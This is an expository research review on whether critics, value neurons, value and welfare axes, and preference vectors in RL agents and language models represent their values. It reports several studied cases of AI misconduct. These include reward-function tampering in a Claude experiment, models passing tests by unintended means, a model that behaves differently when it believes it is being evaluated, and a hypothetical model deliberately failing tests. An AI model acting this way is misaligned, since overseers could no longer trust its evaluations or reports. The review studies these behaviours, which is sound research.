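A critic can also learn a different goal from its actor. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward was 10 points for a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. They report that, in place of the coin, the actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value a location. Reading the agent's values from its critic would therefore have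 given the wrong explanation of its behaviour.

The trained actor doesn't use the critic's estimates, so nothing in the agent is trying to satisfy them. That is a problem for anyone who would defend the critic by saying that the agent valued the location but its actor was bad at getting there.

### Whether trained policies pursue reward

A critic might still reveal a policy's values if training made the policy pursue the reward that the critic predicts. Alex Turner argues in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that training generally doesn't do this. His argument concerns methods that adjust a policy directly, including REINFORCE and PPO, the actor-critic method that Langosco and colleagues used.

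Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot wasn't thinking about the button, the press doesn't strengthen any thought about it. The robot may later learn that it could press the button itself, but it would have no particular reason to. Turner adds that a robot that cares about tidying has a reason not to, because rewarding itself for pressing buttons would make it tidy less in future.

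Turner responds to the objection that training selects high-reward policies by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the only red object in a maze is the goal, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red things. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success, but people mostly care about other things.

How networks are trained supports part of this argument. *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* explains that the reward usually changes the weights after the network has processed an input, so it doesn't affect that processing. But some systems receive rewards as inputs. In algorithm distillation, for example, a network uses a record of past actions and their rewards to choose the next action.

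Language models also weaken Turner's original argument. He had assumed that a system would know nothing about reward early in training, but a language model has read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. In a follow-up, Turner withdraws that assumption and considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a system that would reliably skip the task to get reward rather than do the task for no reward. As evidence, he cites an Anthropic experiment in which a Claude model was gradually encouraged to tamper with its own reward function and did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Models often find unintended ways to pass a test, but Turner argues that this is a different behaviour.

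The number is encouraging but covers only tampering. A model could also choose ordinary actions because it expects them to score well, and Turner admits nobody has a reliable test for this motive. Systems that plan pose another difficulty. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern replied to Turner that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do aim at reward. Turner suspects the key factor is how much of a system's computation at run time is search.

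Turner's argument refutes the idea that a learner must want reward, but not Byrnes's view. If a value function rates candy highly because candy once predicted reward, it can make an agent pursue candy for as long as the agent consults the function.

### Values implicit in a policy

Someone could reply that deleting the critic doesn't delete the values, because the policy has absorbed them. There is an ideal case in which this is exactly true. Suppose a policy is *soft-optimal*, meaning that it achieves the best possible combination of reward and randomness, with a positive number $\tau$ setting how much randomness counts. Then

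$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = \frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\tau},$$

where $Q$ and $V$ now include the credit for future randomness, and $V$ also includes it for the current choice. Suppose turning left is worth 1, turning right is worth 0.5, and $\tau = 0.5$. Then $V$ is about 1.157, and the policy turns left with probability 0.73 and right with probability 0.27. Anyone who knew $\tau$ could work backwards from those probabilities and learn that left is worth 0.5 more than right.

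However, if both turns were worth 10 more, $V$ would also rise by 10 and the probabilities would stay the same. We can tell from the probabilities which action is better in a given state, but not directly which of two states is better, and ranking states was a large part of the critic's appeal. We also can't tell from them how strong a preference is, because a gap of 5 with $\tau = 5$ would produce the same choices.

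The policy also does not determine a unique reward function. Suppose a robot passes through a hall on its way to an exit worth 1, and future rewards are not discounted. Adding 0.5 for entering the hall and subtracting 0.5 for leaving it does not change the soft-optimal policy. But the adjusted reward function seems to describe a robot that likes the hall, while the original seems to describe one that is indifferent to it. Developers use these adjustments, called *reward shaping*, to speed up learning. Turner regards them as the clearest counterexample to the idea that rewards express what is ultimately good.

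Real policies aren't soft-optimal for their training reward, because they are trained on limited experience, their networks can't represent every policy, and training stops before they are perfect. But any policy that gives every action some chance is soft-optimal for a reward constructed from the policy itself, $r(s,a) = \tau \log \pi(a \mid s)$, even if the policy comes from an untrained network with random weights. Values attributed in this way only redescribe behaviour, so they can't help to decide whether a network's behaviour reflects what it values. Instrumentalists may accept them, but realists need a state inside the network.

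A policy network might still contain such a state. When Garcin and colleagues separated the actor from the critic, the actor's activations carried 37 percent more information about future reward than those of a shared network, even though the actor wasn't trained to predict reward. The increase was mostly because the agents encountered situations that contained more of this information, and the actors extracted about the same share of it as before. The result also doesn't show that the actors used the information to choose actions.

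### Value functions in use

Whether a value function is a plausible seat of values depends a great deal on whether the system consults it when it acts:

| System | Role of the value function | Effect of deleting it after training |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained with REINFORCE alone | None | Nothing to delete |
| Policy trained with a separate critic | Guides training only | None |
| Deep Q-network | Scores each possible action | The system can't choose |
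| AlphaGo | Rates positions it might reach | Its choice of moves changes |
| Byrnes's model-based agent | Rates plans, and keeps learning | It can't compare long-term prospects |

AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, is one of the clearest existing cases. Butlin notes in his talk that its value network rates possible future positions during play, and that these ratings affect its moves without reward or further learning. If a researcher raised the rating of one position, the program would become more likely to play towards it. AlphaGo's value function therefore passes the causal test that a discarded critic fails.

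AlphaGo's rating of a position could still be a belief about who is likely to win. If a programmer changed AlphaGo to prefer positions with low ratings, the same value network would help it play badly. The ratings may still have something to do with AlphaGo's values, because any representation would have the opposite effect if the rest of the system used it in the opposite way. It is more sensible to attribute the value to the ratings and the rule for using them together. As with the Sokoban network, part of the goal is in how the system works rather than in any changing state.

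*Desire homuncularism* raises the separate doubt that a system like AlphaGo truly cares about winning, because its goal is too "thin", like a thermostat's. AlphaGo distinguishes an enormous number of positions but rates them all for a single purpose. This may be a good reason to deny that AlphaGo cares in the way a person does. But the objection concerns how rich a system's values must be, and a thin goal could still explain the system's choices.

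People and animals learn throughout their lives, so the same estimates can guide both their actions and their learning. *Two notions of a goal* observes that an agent whose training has ended continues to act but no longer learns from feedback. This is why theories of desire based on the dopamine system don't transfer easily to a finished network. An ordinary chat model generates its answers without using the critic that may have helped train it. If it has operative values, they must be in the policy network itself, perhaps as estimates of success that the network learned to compute and use.

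## Estimates of success inside language models

If a chat model has learned to estimate how well its answer is going, it has something like a critic inside its policy, where the estimate can affect what it writes next. In 2026, three research teams reported such signals. They could show a model's values, or only how well it is doing at whatever goal it is pursuing.

### Predicting whether an answer will be right

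Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, treated a partly written answer as a state whose value is the probability that the model will get the question right if it continues from there. They trained a probe to estimate this value from the activations of a single layer. The probe learned from prediction errors, like a critic in reinforcement learning, with a final reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

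Xu and colleagues then removed most of the probe's inputs, starting with those it weighted least. In early layers of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe worked about as well with less than 1 percent of the numbers in the activation, a few dozen out of several thousand. The researchers call these numbers *value neurons*. They also found value neurons in Llama and Phi models, and on tests of coding and instruction following.

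Before the model has written anything, the probe predicts success only modestly well. Xu and colleagues measured how often the probe rated a question the model would get right above one it would get wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across four small models and two tests, the average was 0.67, with the number of inputs chosen to give the best result. Question length alone scored 0.62, and for the smallest model it did better than the value neurons on both tests. So at this stage the probe may partly be detecting how hard a question looks. Asking the models how confident they were scored 0.52. By the end of an answer, the probe mostly scored above 0.8.

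Xu and colleagues also looked for prediction errors in the model's activations. They split each answer into paragraphs and had the model finish it several times from each break. If 4 in 10 attempts succeed before a paragraph and 9 in 10 after it, for example, the paragraph has raised the value by 0.5. Another small set of activations predicted such changes. The researchers call these *dopamine neurons*, after the brain cells that respond to unexpected reward. One of them peaked when the model found a key step in one problem and dipped when it made a logical mistake in another. The probe was used only on changes larger than 0.3, so the result is little evidence about smaller ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024) had earlier looked for prediction errors in a model learning from rewards in its prompt, by comparing the model's internal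 features with the prediction errors of reinforcement learning agents.

The dopamine neurons were useful for choosing between steps. Three models wrote four versions of each paragraph, and a separate program kept the version with the highest score from the dopamine probe. Average accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, was 72.3 percent, compared with 66.1 percent with random choices. The activations contain useful information about progress, but the experiment doesn't show that the model uses it, because the separate program made the choices.

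### Removing the value neurons

Xu and colleagues tested whether a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning relies on its value neurons. They set the top 1 percent of these neurons to zero in one layer at a time, from layer 2 to layer 5. The model's score on MATH500 fell from 75.2 percent to an average of 20.3 percent, and to 1.2 percent for layer 5. When they zeroed the same number of random neurons instead, the average was 74.6 percent.

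The damage was mostly limited to tests of reasoning. These are the results for layer 2:

| Test | Type | Normal score (%) | Score without value neurons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Reasoning | 75.2 | 37.0 |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | 93.0 | 52.8 |
| ARC | Reasoning | 82.2 | 66.2 |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 42.6 | 46.2 |
| EntityQuestions | Factual recall | 27.2 | 24.2 |

Xu and colleagues think this may mean that the neurons are specifically related to reward, but they describe the evidence as preliminary. A probe trained on different answers might pick out different neurons. The value neurons may also overlap with unusually large activations in the residual stream, and deleting those could disrupt a network whatever they represent. The model needs other neurons too. Zeroing layer 3 neurons chosen by Wanda, a standard method for deciding which parts of a network to keep, cut the MATH500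 score to 48.2 percent.

The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. A student who lost all sense of how an exam was going could still do most of the sums, so a drop to 1.2 percent looks more like general damage than the loss of an estimate of success. The difference between reasoning and recall might just reflect answer length, since recalling a fact takes a few tokens and solving a maths problem can take hundreds. If the damage spoiled one token in 200, and any spoiled token ruined the answer, about 98 percent of five-token answers would be unaffected, but only 37 percent of 200-token answers.

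Changing a model's confidence does not have to make it worse at maths. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) studied three 32-billion-parameter models that reason at length before answering. In about 87 percent of attempts, the models considered only one answer, yet they proposed an answer about eight times on average. The researchers repeatedly asked the models how confident they were and found a direction that separated high confidence from low. Steering the models along this direction partway through an attempt shortened the response by up to about 1,300 tokens or lengthened it by up to about 2,500, with little loss of accuracy. If the value neurons only carried confidence, removing them would probably have had a similarly mild effect.

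### A direction for being on the right track

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, built their signal from a guessing game instead of maths problems. The player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and gets +1 or −1 after each attempt. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 300 of these games in the style of Qwen3-8B, and the researchers recorded Qwen's activations as it processed them.

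Suppose the player has worked out the rule and changes "I just ate a sandwich" to "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it." The paragraph starts to satisfy the rule at the dash. Jiang and colleagues took the average activation after this point and subtracted the average before it:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{after}} - \bar{h}_{\text{before}}.$$

The average of $v$ over all the games is the *value axis*. They then measured how closely other activations pointed in the same direction.

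Readings along the axis also distinguished "before" from "after" almost perfectly for 25 rules that the researchers had not used to build it. Position in the paragraph could explain this result, because the tokens after the dash come later in both the new games and the old ones.

Better evidence comes from tasks unrelated to the game. Jiang and colleagues had Qwen answer 455 questions from AIME, a maths competition, and then asked it whether its answer was correct. The reading was higher for "yes" than for "no". When they asked whether the answer was *incorrect*, the pattern reversed, so the axis isn't just a signal for agreement. Answers in which Qwen backtracked, using words like "Wait" or "Actually", had lower readings on average, and the reading dropped sharply just before Qwen backtracked.

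Steering Qwen along the axis towards high value made it more likely to call its answers correct and less likely to backtrack, while steering it towards low value did the opposite. On programming puzzles, Qwen wrote shorter solutions with fewer comments when steered towards high value. Jiang and colleagues conclude that Qwen estimates how likely its current approach is to succeed, and that this estimate helps determine whether it continues with that approach or changes it.

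Some details fit this conclusion less well. When the researchers degraded correct programs in various ways, shuffling the lines lowered the reading most clearly, followed by renaming all the variables to single letters. Renaming makes a program harder to read but not wrong, yet it had a clearer effect than real bugs did. So the axis partly tracks whether code looks like good code. Jiang and colleagues also checked which tokens the axis makes more likely. They point to encouraging ones, such as the Chinese for "bonus points" and "figure out a way", but the top two mean "other issues" and "omission".

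They studied the axis mainly in one fairly small model, and they say that building it from a single kind of game may have given the axis features specific to that game.

### Reward and punishment in an emoji maze

A third team, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *How's it going?*, trained models in a maze built from emoji without obvious emotional associations, so that the rewards had as little meaning as possible. They rewarded models for reaching a triangular ruler, punished them for reaching a card index, and did neither for a receipt. After training, they calculated a reward direction by taking the average activation for choices that led to the ruler and subtracting the average for other choices. They calculated a punishment direction in the same way for the card index.

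The two directions were nearly opposite. This is partly a result of the method, because each direction is an average minus a mixture of the other two averages. If the averages for the three emoji formed an equilateral triangle, the cosine of the angle between the directions would be −0.5, where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means unrelated. Measuring each direction from the neutral receipt alone would give +0.5 for the same triangle. Han has reported that the directions are still opposite under this stricter method, which suggests that the opposition is not just a product of the original method.

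Han and colleagues then used the directions on tasks unrelated to the maze. Steering with the punishment direction made models describe themselves more negatively, express more uncertainty, backtrack excessively and refuse harmless requests. Steering with the reward direction had the opposite effects. Readings along the axis also distinguished right from wrong answers to maths and general knowledge questions, even among answers given with similar confidence. The axis therefore seems to track more than confidence.

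Maze training did not create this axis. Directions taken from a trained model had the same effects when the researchers added them to a copy that had not been trained on the maze. They also worked in models that had only been pre-trained. Swapping which emoji brought reward made no difference, and the effects largely remained when the researchers replaced reinforcement learning with supervised training, in which a model learns from examples. Han and colleagues call the axis a *functional welfare axis*, meaning an estimate of how well or badly a system is doing relative to its goals. They do not claim that the models experience anything.

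The signal may be less tidy than the word "axis" suggests. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, reproduced the axis in Gemma-3-27B and found that repeatedly rejecting the model's answers moved the reading towards distress. Other measures moved the same way but differed on which situations were worst. On impossible puzzles, for example, another AI model rated Gemma's replies as highly frustrated, while an internal probe for frustration barely moved. Jhaveri and colleagues think there is probably a family of related states rather than one.

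### Expecting success and preferring an outcome

People often choose something they are less likely to succeed at because they care about it more. Suppose a network has a 0.9 chance of succeeding at task A and a 0.3 chance at task B, but success is worth 1 to it at A and 5 at B. The expected value is 0.9 for A and 1.5 for B, so the network chooses B. A signal that tracks the chance of success would still be higher for A, and a researcher who took it for a preference would wrongly predict that the network chooses A.

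One experiment by Jiang and colleagues seems at first sight to show that the value axis captures preferences. They trained 50 copies of Qwen to favour one word each, such as "accordion", using *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They then inserted each word from a list as the model's own answer and checked which had the highest reading on the axis. The favoured word came top 21 percent of the time before training, which is about chance, and 36.2 percent afterwards, although the training objective did not include the axis. The effect also appeared in ordinary sentences containing the word.

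The effect also appeared in programming. A model told to use its favoured word in variable names wrote fewer comments and shorter programs, as if it had been steered towards high value. Other words had no such effect. Models trained to avoid a word wrote longer programs when they used it.

But the same training raised the rate at which the models picked their favoured word from 27 to 88 percent. If the reading measured how much a model favoured a word, the favoured word should have ranked first far more often than 36.2 percent of the time. A more plausible explanation is that training made saying "accordion" a way of succeeding, and that the axis registers this success fairly weakly once the word appears.

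Jiang and colleagues also tested more directly whether the axis represents preference. They took Qwen without the word training and steered it along the axis at the point where one option appeared in the user's list. If the axis measured how attractive an option was, steering upward should have made Qwen pick that option more often. Instead, Qwen picked it about 38 percent of the time without steering and less often with strong steering in either direction.

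This result also counts against a weaker interpretation, that the axis forecasts how well each option would turn out. A network that multiplies each option's chance of success by its worth should choose an option more often when that chance rises. Jiang and colleagues suggest instead that the axis reflects how confident the model is in what it is doing, and that the model isn't doing anything yet while it reads a list. The results of the word training fit this explanation. In ten of the trained models, the share of cases in which the favoured word had the highest reading rose from 24.1 to 35.9 percent when the word was in the model's answer, but only from 19.3 to 20.2 percent when it was in the user's list.

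The researchers did find a direction that affected choices. They compared the paragraph in which the player first satisfied the rule with the next one, written after the player had received +1, and called the difference the *boundary axis*. Raising an option along this axis made Qwen pick it 44.1 percent of the time, up from 37.7 percent. They steered at the same words as before, so steering there can work, and the value axis must have failed for some other reason. After the word training, the preferred word also scored higher on the boundary axis, both in the list and in the answer.

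Jiang and colleagues think the boundary axis may represent how good something is, meaning how likely it is to win the user's approval. That makes it a better candidate than the value axis for an evaluative representation, though its effect on choices is small. It could still represent a belief about what the user will approve of, since the game never separates approval from quality.

The emoji maze also suggests that the functional welfare axis does not show what a model likes. If it did, training that linked the axis to a ruler emoji might be expected to make the model like rulers in general. Han doubts that this happened. The team asked some questions that could have revealed such a liking, but the answers were unclear, and Han says they did not study the matter rigorously. The axis may be a very general signal that training attached to a very local goal, so that reaching the ruler counts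 as doing well only inside the maze.

Real requests show why the value axis shouldn't be interpreted as a measure of liking. Jiang and colleagues measured Qwen's readings for about 57,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Some of the highest readings came from requests to extract figures from a passage about a company's finances and put them in a fixed format. Some of the lowest came from "is Taiwan China?" and a request for a one-paragraph synopsis of *Swan Lake*. Confidence about a task with precise instructions is a more plausible explanation for the high readings than a liking for accounting. The low reading for the Taiwan question fits either interpretation, because a model could be unsure how to answer it or averse to answering it. Neither interpretation obviously explains the low reading for the *Swan Lake* request.

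### Progress towards an unnamed goal

An estimate of success seems to imply that there is a goal, but it does not show what the goal is. The animal in Juechems and Summerfield's account, 3 units short of food and 4 short of water, was 5 units from its setpoint. An animal that was 5 units short of food and had all the water it needed would be just as far away. Someone who could read only the distance would know how badly each animal was doing, and could see it improve, but would not know whether it needed food, water or both.

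The value neurons imply even less about what a model values, because Xu and colleagues chose right answers as the standard of success. If a model deliberately failed a test, an accurate probe of this kind would give readings close to 0, even though the model was achieving its aim. The probe predicts whether answers will be right, and it would do so even for a model that didn't care about being right.

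The two axes are stronger evidence that the model has a goal of some kind. A low reading makes a model check its work or try something else, which only makes sense relative to some standard. Similarly, a thermostat needs a desired temperature to compare with the actual one in order to control the heating. The goal can be trivial and brief, though. In the guessing game, success meant including a dash, and nobody would say that Qwen values dashes.

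It also isn't always clear whose goal the model is representing. In a model that has only been pre-trained, the functional welfare axis may represent how well things are going for whoever the text is about.

Jhaveri and colleagues object that Han and colleagues' definition of functional welfare makes the state too easy to attribute. Even someone who knew a model's goal could not predict much from a low estimate of success, because a model that represents itself as failing might equally cheat, give up or become apprehensive. Jhaveri and colleagues therefore define functional welfare by the behaviour that varies with the estimate, not by the estimate alone.

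A realist's best response is to use the signal indirectly, by putting a model in many situations and seeing which outcomes raise its reading. An observer can work out which team a football fan supports in the same way, by watching when the fan cheers. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the value axis could help measure a model's goals without relying on its self-reports. In their word experiment, a simple version of this method, the readings for the favoured word rose in 44 of the 50 models. But a researcher who guessed the favoured word from the highest reading on a single list would have been wrong nearly two times out of three. The researcher would also have to think of the right outcome to test, which is much harder when nobody knows what the training instilled.

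A rise in the reading can also be ambiguous. Jiang and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained on invented documents about "Wood Labs", a company that evaluates AI systems. The model had also learned to add labels called type hints to its code when it thought it was being evaluated. Its readings were about 0.7 standard deviations higher when the prompt mentioned Wood Labs, while the original model showed almost no difference. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model may associate evaluation with reward, or that mentioning Wood Labs may simply give the task a clearer standard of success. Only the first explanation would give us much information about the model's goals.

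A more informative experiment would set two goals against each other. A researcher could take a model trained to favour "accordion", tell it to include "kite" and avoid "accordion", and then read the value axis after each word. If only "kite" raised the reading, the axis would be tracking the instruction. If only "accordion" did, the axis would be tracking the trained goal even while the model obeyed the instruction, which is the kind of hidden conflict that realists hope to find. If both did, the model would have two standards of success, and the axis would not show which one the model would give up for the other.

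## Internal directions that predict and change a language model's choices

To find a model's preferences, researchers can summarise its choices as numbers and look for representations of those numbers in its activations. They start with choices because how well a model expects to do at a task doesn't show whether it would pick that task over another.

### From choices to utilities

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected the preferences of 23 language models over 500 possible events. They showed each model two events at a time, each described in a short text such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had it choose one by answering "A" or "B". They asked each question ten times in each order, so that any bias towards the first option would cancel out.

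They turned these choices into numbers with a *Thurstone model*. It assumes that an option's appeal varies from one occasion to the next around an average $\mu$, with variance $\sigma^2$. The average is the option's *utility*, and the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(x) - \mu(y)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x) + \sigma^2(y)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. If both variances are 1 and the utilities differ by 1, the chooser picks the better option with probability $\Phi(1/\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.76$. Fitting the model means adjusting the averages and variances until the predicted probabilities match the observed ones. Utilities have no natural zero, since adding 10 to all of them changes no prediction. They show which of two events a model favours, but not whether it likes either one.

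The utilities fitted to OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted its preference in 92.0 percent of pairs left out of the fitting, compared with 50.3 percent for a hypothetical model that answered at random. Utilities generally fitted more capable models better. These models' preferences were also more consistent, and in the largest models fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A stricter test used gambles. A consistent chooser should give a 50 percent chance of $100 a utility halfway between those of $100 and of nothing, and more capable models came closer to doing so.

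Mazeika and colleagues then trained linear probes on three Llama models to predict each event's utility from the activations it produced. The probe for the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, did little better than chance. The probe for the largest, with 70 billion, was almost as accurate as utilities fitted directly to the choices. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have meaningful values "in a decision-theoretic sense" and that these values become more coherent with scale.

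That sense is weak, because a program that always picked the longer description would never contradict itself, and a Thurstone model would fit it perfectly. Coherent preferences across parrots, money and legal rights are less likely to arise by accident, but a model could acquire them by learning what people usually prefer. In fact, more capable models had more similar utilities, which Mazeika and colleagues attributed to overlapping training data. The probes also don't show that the model uses the utilities.

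Models' preferences may not be coherent on every subject either. Berg and Kaiser cite Mikaelson and colleagues (2025), who found that models had some graded preferences about AI-specific outcomes, but that these were often inconsistent.

### The preference vector

Gilg and colleagues fitted the same kind of utilities to choices between tasks. They took 6,000 tasks from five public collections, including real requests to ChatGPT and competition maths problems. They fitted a probe on 4,000 tasks, tuned it on 1,000 and tested it on the rest. They call the probe's direction $w$ the *preference vector*.

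When the researchers left an entire topic out of the fitting and tested the probe on that topic, the correlation fell only from the 0.867 measured on new tasks to 0.834 for Gemma, and from 0.943 to 0.872 for Qwen. A probe fitted without any maths problems, for example, could still place them fairly well among the other tasks.

To check that the probe wasn't just detecting descriptive features, Gilg and colleagues fitted a second probe to the output of a text encoder, a separate network that turns a passage into a vector representing its content. The encoder received the same information about each task but played no role in the choice. The second probe predicted the utilities less well than the first, and the gap widened on new topics.

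This is useful evidence, but the encoder is smaller than either model and may just describe tasks less well. A stricter test would be to predict Gemma's choices from Qwen's activations. If Qwen's activations predicted those choices as well as Gemma's own do, the probe would probably be detecting general knowledge about what chat assistants like to do.

Tests that change the model's preferences are more convincing, because the task stays the same. Gilg and colleagues gave the model instructions such as "you adore cheese" and found that the resulting shifts in the probe's readings correlated at about 0.95 with the changes in the model's choices. In a harder version, they gave the model a maths problem about cheese after telling it that it loved cheese and found maths tedious, or the reverse. The instruction doesn't specify which preference should take priority, but the readings still correlated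 with the choices at 0.88.

Another test changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography, making the character either fascinated or bored by a subject such as talks on AI. Of the probe's readings for 50 tasks, the reading for the task on that subject changed most in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen. A probe that only measured how often a subject came up would be unlikely to produce this result, since both versions mention the subject.

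### Steering the choice

Gilg and colleagues moved Gemma's probability of choosing one of two tasks from about 0.01 to about 0.99 by steering both tasks at once, in opposite directions. They steered at layer 23 of 62, over 150 pairs of tasks, at strengths of up to 6 percent of the average activation size. They chose that range of strengths after looking at the results, so these figures may slightly overstate the effect, but an effect this large doesn't depend on the exact cut-off.

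Steering only one of the tasks had about half the effect. When both tasks were harmless, steering one down could stop Gemma from choosing it at all, while steering it up made Gemma only slightly more likely to choose it. Gilg and colleagues suggest that Gemma already rates most ordinary tasks highly, leaving little room to raise them. We would expect this if the direction represented a level of approval with a ceiling.

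In a small trial on Qwen with ten pairs of tasks, switching from negative to positive steering shifted the choice probability by at most 0.06 at any of six layers, compared with 0.94 on Gemma. Steering up to 40 times harder never raised the shift above 0.17. Yet the probe at the layer with the largest shift was more accurate than the one used to steer Gemma. Qwen's direction may predict the model's choices without causing them.

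The method could also be at fault. Qwen-3.5-122B is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Other researchers have found that adding a single direction has less effect on such models. Ten pairs are too few to decide between these explanations.

### Why the vector is not unique

Because of two experiments, Gilg and colleagues don't claim that their direction is the only one. In one, they removed the preference vector from Gemma's recorded activations, fitted a new probe to what remained, and repeated the process. The new probes predicted utilities almost as well as the first one on familiar topics, but accuracy on topics left out of the fitting collapsed as soon as they removed the original vector.

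Many directions correlate with Gemma's preferences, but most seem to do so because they track features of particular topics. The original vector more plausibly represents preference in general, though the second direction predicted preferences under other personas nearly as well.

The other experiment removed the vector from the activations while Gemma was choosing. About 98 to 99 percent of its choices stayed the same, even at layer 23, where steering had been most effective. Removing a random direction left only 75 to 96 percent the same. So Gemma can make nearly all its usual choices without the vector, even though steering with it can completely control them.

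This is a serious problem for calling the vector an operative value, because considerations would normally have to change Gemma's choices through such a value. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the computation may be spread over many other directions. They also say that removing any single direction from a space of 5,376 dimensions might be too small a change to matter, but removing random directions had a larger effect, which counts against this explanation.

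Gilg and colleagues recognise that removing several directions at once would help to test for redundancy. Until someone does this, redundancy is a reasonable guess.

Their patching experiment locates the choice itself more closely. They showed Gemma the same two tasks in both orders and copied the activation at the end of the user's turn from one run to the other. Copying it at every layer flipped the choice in 56.9 percent of cases. Copying it at a single layer worked best from about layer 28 to layer 34, after the layers where steering the tasks had the most effect. This suggests that Gemma first evaluates each task and then stores a decision at the end of the turn.

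At least part of what the activation stores is a decision rather than an evaluation. In a follow-up with 200 of these orderings, copying the activation flipped about 84 percent of choices when the tasks stayed the same, and about 31 percent when the researchers replaced both tasks with unrelated ones. Because the activation can make Gemma choose the second task even after both tasks have been replaced, it seems to mean something like "pick the second one".

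### An axis for what is good and what is true

The preference vector also responds to truth, although Gilg and colleagues fitted the probe to choices between tasks, without truth labels. They took statements that both models could correctly identify as true or false and either asked the model to repeat them or presented them as its answers. On average, the probe's readings were about 1.9 standard deviations higher for true statements than for false ones on Gemma, and about 1.3 higher on Qwen.

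Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, had Qwen2.5-14B support or oppose statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option". They then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the model's activations varied most. At layer 28 of 48, the activations' positions along this direction had a correlation of 0.892 with the model's decisions.

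Steering along this direction also changed other judgements. The model rated news headlines as more positive or more negative, depending on which way it was steered. When it had to choose between two words without context, steering shifted its choice between "correct" and "incorrect" but not between "apple" and "banana".

Lu and colleagues also had the model judge whether one letter comes before another in the alphabet, and derived a truth axis from these judgements. Readings along this axis correlated at 0.995 with readings along their original direction. The correlation was 0.964 for an axis based on whether words were positive or negative. They call their direction the *valence-assent axis* because it joins what the model treats as good with what it accepts as true. They found similar effects in all eight models they tested.

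These correlations are less striking than they look. Suppose two axes both separate true statements from false ones, with the two groups six standard deviations apart on each axis. The readings will correlate at 0.9 even if the order of statements within each group on one axis is unrelated to their order on the other. The correlation shows that both axes separate true statements from false ones, but not that they are the same axis.

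The link between opinion and truth also comes partly from the method. Supporting the statement that abortion should be legal is a way of agreeing with it, so a direction for support could just be a direction for agreement, which would also apply to statements about the alphabet. The results for headlines and isolated words are more interesting, because preferring "correct" to "incorrect" doesn't involve agreeing with a statement.

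Lu and colleagues also found that the axis affects reasoning. They had models explain their reasoning before answering, and steered them towards the wrong answer. When steered to agree that "ice" comes before "house" in the dictionary, a model would write that "i" comes before "h" and conclude that the claim was true. The model constructs an argument for the answer it is steered towards, which Lu and colleagues compare to motivated reasoning in people.

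The truth readings on the preference vector may have a simpler explanation. Developers train chat models to avoid saying false things, so the model may prefer not to repeat a falsehood when asked. If so, the vector is measuring a preference for saying what is true, as a measure of preference should, rather than mixing up truth with goodness. This explanation doesn't work for the valence-assent axis, because there the model was deciding what was true, not choosing whether to say it.

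### Moral value in the wrong place

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested whether models distinguish between different kinds of goodness, such as moral goodness and good grammar. They wrote 68 sentences in which the morality of an action and the quality of the grammar varied independently. People's ratings of the two were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05. The correlation was much higher for three models, at 0.58 for GPT-3.5, 0.46 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.33 for Gemma-2-9B.

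For example, on a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen rated the grammar of "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" at −3.77, although the sentence has no grammatical errors. A sentence about using retirement savings to fund clean water scored 9.29.

Prices showed the same pattern. Cho and colleagues placed an object such as a watch or a clock in each story and asked the models what it was worth. When Qwen saw the objects alone, its ratings correlated with the objects' real prices at 0.78. In the stories, that correlation fell to 0.24, and the ratings correlated with the morality of the action at 0.73. Qwen seemed to rate a watch worn by a nurse at a kidney donation higher than a comparable object next to someone selling fake cancer medicine.

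The influence went only one way, as bad grammar and cheap objects had almost no effect on how the models rated the morality of an action. Newer closed models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0, kept their ratings of each kind of value separate. Researchers can't inspect these models' activations, so it isn't clear whether they represent the kinds of value separately or have only learned to give separate ratings.

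Cho and colleagues then found a direction for morality in the open models by comparing activations for very good and very bad actions. Removing or reversing it made Qwen's moral ratings worse but improved its ratings of grammar and price. At the best layer, the correlation between its price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55.

This is evidence against a model having a single direction for everything good, because removing such a direction should have damaged all three kinds of rating. The experiment also comes closer to a test of mediation than most steering experiments do. Someone's cruelty in the story changed the model's rating of a watch, and interfering with the moral direction reduced that effect. This shows that the direction affects the model's judgements, but the experiment didn't test whether it also affects choices between actions.

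### Choices that depend on a hidden state

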